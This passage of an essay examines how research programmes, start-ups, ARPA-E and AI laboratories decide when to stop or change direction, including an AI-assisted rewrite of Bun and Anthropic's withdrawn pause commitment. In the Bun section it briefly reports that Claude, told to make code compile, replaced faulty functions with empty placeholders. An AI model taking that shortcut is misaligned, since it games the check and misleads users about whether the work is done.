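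Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. In one experiment, petroleum geologists did the opposite, becoming less willing to pay for another well the more dry wells a venture had drilled. Geologists can infer something fairly clear about the next well from a dry one, whereas a poor result in AI research often has several possible explanations, so researchers can more easily justify investing more.

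Managers may also have a selfish reason to continue a failing project. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people, in which observers saw people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A manager who drops a failing project may therefore look unreliable even when she is right to drop it. If she has announced a stopping rule beforehand, she can stop the project and still keep her word.

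Managers can also let someone other than the person who started a project decide whether it continues. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. However, a newcomer understands the work less well.

In an experiment with 100 business students, having alternative investments available limited how much they kept putting into a failing one. A small backup project, like the implosion group at Los Alamos, may therefore make the main project easier to give up as well as quicker to replace.

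### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The best experimental evidence on stopping comes from start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four randomised trials involving 759 firms. The trials took place in Milan in 2016 (116 firms) and 2017 (250), Turin in 2018 (132) and London in 2019 (261).

All the founders attended the same number of training sessions and learned the same business tools, such as customer interviews and surveys. The researchers taught a randomly chosen half to use these tools as a scientist would. These founders wrote down a theory of why their idea should work, derived hypotheses from it, tested them, and revised their beliefs. The others could use the tools however they liked.

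A London founder who sold consumer electronics thought customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

Research assistants then telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They counted a change of direction as radical if a firm made a major change to what it offered or whom it sold to. The table compares the average for all firms with the estimated effect of the scientific training.

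| Outcome | Average, all firms | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project | 34% | +9.8 percentage points |
| Changed direction once | 24% | +8.3 points |
| Changed direction twice | 11% | No clear effect |
| Changed direction more than twice | 6% | −3.7 points |
| Revenue during the study | €15,754 | +€6,999 |

Founders with the scientific training also ended their projects about 2.7 weeks earlier. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more aware of ways their ideas could fail, so they demanded better evidence before committing to them. It also helped them rank their ideas at the start, which would explain why they changed direction once or twice and then stopped looking.

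This is strong evidence that training can lead people to stop sooner. The estimated effect on stopping was positive in all four trials, although it was small and uncertain in the first. The evidence on revenue is weaker. The average gain was statistically significant when the four trials were combined, but in only one of them individually. Many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect the average.

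The trials could not show whether the abandoned ideas would have failed. The trained firms earned more on average even though more of them closed, which suggests that their founders were not mostly giving up good ideas. But an idea that needed three years to succeed would have looked like a failure within 16 months, as would many research programmes.

The training also combined several habits, so the trials did not isolate the effect of setting a stopping condition in advance. Researchers at an AI laboratory might gain less from the same training because they already know how to test a hypothesis. Their managers may gain more if they choose the company's priorities less carefully than the researchers choose experiments. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders came close to setting a stopping condition in advance, but it had no score at which the team would stop.

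### Paying in stages

A funder can reduce the cost of a wrong direction by committing only part of the money at first. Most public research agencies award a grant and then leave the scientists alone. ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk technology, keeps control after making an award. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each for about three years. The teams report every quarter, and the programme director can change their milestones, budgets or timetables, or end a project.

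Funding a project in stages lets the agency learn more about it before committing the rest of the money. If the agency spends evenly over three years and stops three of ten projects after the first year, it saves $6 million, enough to fund two new projects in full. The option to stop early makes it less risky to choose unusual proposals. About half of the projects ARPA-E selected between 2009 and 2015 would have missed the cut-off if it had ranked proposals only by reviewers' average scores.

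Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study how its staff managed projects. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor than to strong performance. Projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Even so, staff extended budgets and timelines more often than they cut them. Extra time can be a sensible response to an unexpected delay or a mild form of escalation, and the number of extensions doesn't show which was more common.

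Estimates of how many projects ARPA-E ends vary widely. In early 2014 its acting director said the agency had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5%, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. In Cadenza Innovation's *ARPA-E is quietly backing some of America’s riskiest and most promising climate-saving tech*, Jennifer Gerbi, an agency official, later described a "rule of thirds" in which around a third of projects succeed, a third end early, and a third change to a different technical approach that the agency approves.

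A third of 362 would be about 120 projects. Much of the gap may have arisen because many projects in the 2014 count were still running and could have ended early afterwards. Gerbi was also giving a rule of thumb. Her figures still suggest that ARPA-E projects change approach about as often as they succeed or fail.

Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, the cuts may have disrupted work that was going well, or both. Randomly exempting some projects from cuts would be a better test, but the agency would have to keep paying for work that its staff expected to fail.

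The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes active management and the authority given to programme directors as important to the agency. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute takes the opposite approach and lets the scientists it funds change direction as they like. They publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants set their aims in advance. Both arrangements make it easy to change a plan, but they differ in who decides. A funder's staff can judge a project better than the people doing it only if the funder has clear, measurable goals.

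An AI laboratory can stage compute in the same way, by releasing processors for a larger run only after smaller runs have met their targets. Each stage must be big enough to give a clear result, or the laboratory will repeat the mistake of giving every project too little compute to test its idea. Reviews also take time. A team that spends a week preparing for each quarterly review loses about 8% of its year.

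### Designing parts that can change separately

In a modular design, the parts connect only through agreed interfaces, so engineers can change the inside of one part as long as it still does what the interface requires. For example, if a training program requests data in a fixed format, another team can replace the data store without touching the training code. This limits rework because less of the system depends on the details of any one part.

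Agreed interfaces require extra design work at the start, before anyone knows which parts will need to change. Suppose this work takes 20 weeks, and a later change then takes 2 weeks instead of the 14 it would take in a system where everything depends on everything else. Each change saves 12 weeks, so two changes save more time than the design took. If half the changes cut across the interfaces and still take 14 weeks, the average saving falls to 6 weeks and it takes four changes to recover the design time. The extra work is probably not worthwhile for a programme that expects to change very little.

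Interfaces can also make a product worse by ruling out shortcuts that use several parts together. They offer limited protection when a warship's design changes, because its systems share space and power. A trained AI model is even harder to divide into independent parts. After DeepSeek replaced its model's attention mechanism, it had to train the whole model further.

The software around a model is much easier to divide. Data stores, evaluations and RL environments can all have stable interfaces, but they usually share some code, and a fault in that code can affect everything that uses it. Anthropic's freeze in April 2026 gave its engineers time to rebuild shared code of this kind.

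### Have AI agents made rewrites cheap?

If AI agents can rewrite software quickly, engineers might not need to plan so carefully for change. A striking example is Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days that May.

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes, and Rust's compiler catches most such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. Instead, he used up to 64 copies of Claude at once, for about $165,000. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the manual rewrite would have cost about nine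 times as much, although this comparison leaves out Sumner's own time.

He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth corrected them.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated all the code in about two days, but none of it would compile. Repairing it took most of the 11 days. Sumner wanted to split the new program into about 100 parts so that it would compile faster, but parts of the old program had circular dependencies. After the agents resolved these, they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix.

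Bun's existing tests made the project possible. They contain over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new version. In effect, the tests were a separate module that could be kept while nearly everything else was replaced. They mattered because agents sometimes take shortcuts. When told to make the code compile, Claude once replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to tighten the reviewers' rules.

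The new version removed 128 old faults and introduced 19 known ones, which Sumner says his team has fixed. Sumner, who also made the estimate for a manual rewrite, works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. However, Willison (2026), an outside programmer who writes about AI, confirmed in July that the Rust version was running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, though Bun had not yet put it in a regular release.

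The port is good evidence that agents can greatly reduce the work needed for one kind of change. Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one, and he had tests to check whether it did. A laboratory choosing a new way to train models has no such tests, because nobody yet knows which method will produce the best model. It has to run experiments to find out, and faster coding helps with only part of that work.

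The next table uses invented figures to show how much time agents would save if they wrote code ten times as fast and everything else took as long as before.

| Coding's share of a 10-month change | Time with faster coding |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 2.8 months |

A change of programming language is closer to the last row of the table, and a new pretraining method is closer to the first. Writing the code faster doesn't reduce the number of calculations a training run needs. Agents may also help design experiments or find a more efficient method, which would save more than the table shows, but the laboratory still has to pay for the runs that test whether the method works.

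Cheaper rewrites may increase the total spent on changing direction, because managers can justify changes that would have been too expensive before, including some that turn out to be unnecessary. Sumner says that without the agents he would never have attempted the rewrite, and his team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

### A public promise to stop

A company can also announce in advance the conditions under which it will stop. Managers can set these conditions before they are under pressure to ignore them, and breaking the promise later will damage their reputation. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

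Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Transformer, a publication about AI, called its article on the new policy "The end of voluntary pauses". The change deserves criticism because the old promise was most valuable when the company had a lot to lose by stopping. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so a promise that applies only then gives up much of the protection. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether Anthropic had a significant lead.

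Transformer's headline was too pessimistic about 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that summer, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. But the companies chose when to pause and for how long, so these were not the predictable slowdowns Steven Adler had asked for.

A simple comparison helps to explain when a company can be expected to keep its promise. It has a financial reason to do so if

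D × L × (1 − q) < H + P

Here D is the length of the pause in months, L is what the company loses for each month that its rivals keep working, and q is the share of that loss it avoids because rivals pause too. H is the harm to itself that the company expects to prevent by pausing, and P is what it would lose by breaking its promise.

Suppose a three-month pause costs $2 billion a month, H is $2 billion and P is $1 billion. If the company pauses alone, it loses $6 billion to protect $3 billion, so it has a strong reason to break its promise. If enough rivals also pause to bring q to 60%, the loss falls to $2.4 billion and the company does better by keeping its promise. It would also do better to keep a promise to pause alone for one month, because that would cost $2 billion.

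Short pauses that several companies take together are therefore the most believable. Outside inspection also helps, because a company risks little by breaking a promise if nobody can tell. A law with penalties would increase P further. Companies also find it easier to keep rules that require less drastic steps than stopping. For example, when Astra reached OpenAI's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, the company added controls and limited access but still released the model.

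The comparison includes only harm to the company. A reckless model could do far more damage to other people, who have no say in the decision, so even a promise that a company has every reason to keep may be too weak to protect them.

### Changing direction too often

All these practices make it easier to stop or switch, which helps only if managers don't do so too often. If each transition takes a month, a programme that changes direction once a year loses about 8% of its time, and one that changes every three months loses a third. Frequent changes may also keep a programme from finishing anything. If each new direction takes a month to set up and another six to complete, a programme that switches every six months will abandon each one a month before completing it.

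The start-up trials offer weak evidence on this. Among founders with the scientific training who changed direction, those who did so only once performed better. Camuffo and colleagues did not see this pattern in the comparison group. Across all 759 firms, the correlation between the number of radical changes and revenue was −0.04, close to zero. Firms in trouble may also change more often, so even a strong negative correlation would not have shown that the changes reduced revenue.

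The evidence is also mixed on whether training makes founders change direction more or less often. The first Milan trial found that trained founders did so more often. An earlier version of the combined study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that they did so less often and linked this to better performance. The published version found no clear effect on the total number of changes, only the shift towards a single change.

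A better reason for caution comes from research on scientists, which shows that the pivot penalty falls mainly on the first work after a move. Somebody who moves every year may therefore incur the penalty every year. Nobody has published data on how such repeated moves affect output at an AI laboratory.

Without that data, managers can at least add 50% to the estimated time for a new direction and switch only if it would still be better. The added time is a correction for new directions tending to look easier than they are.
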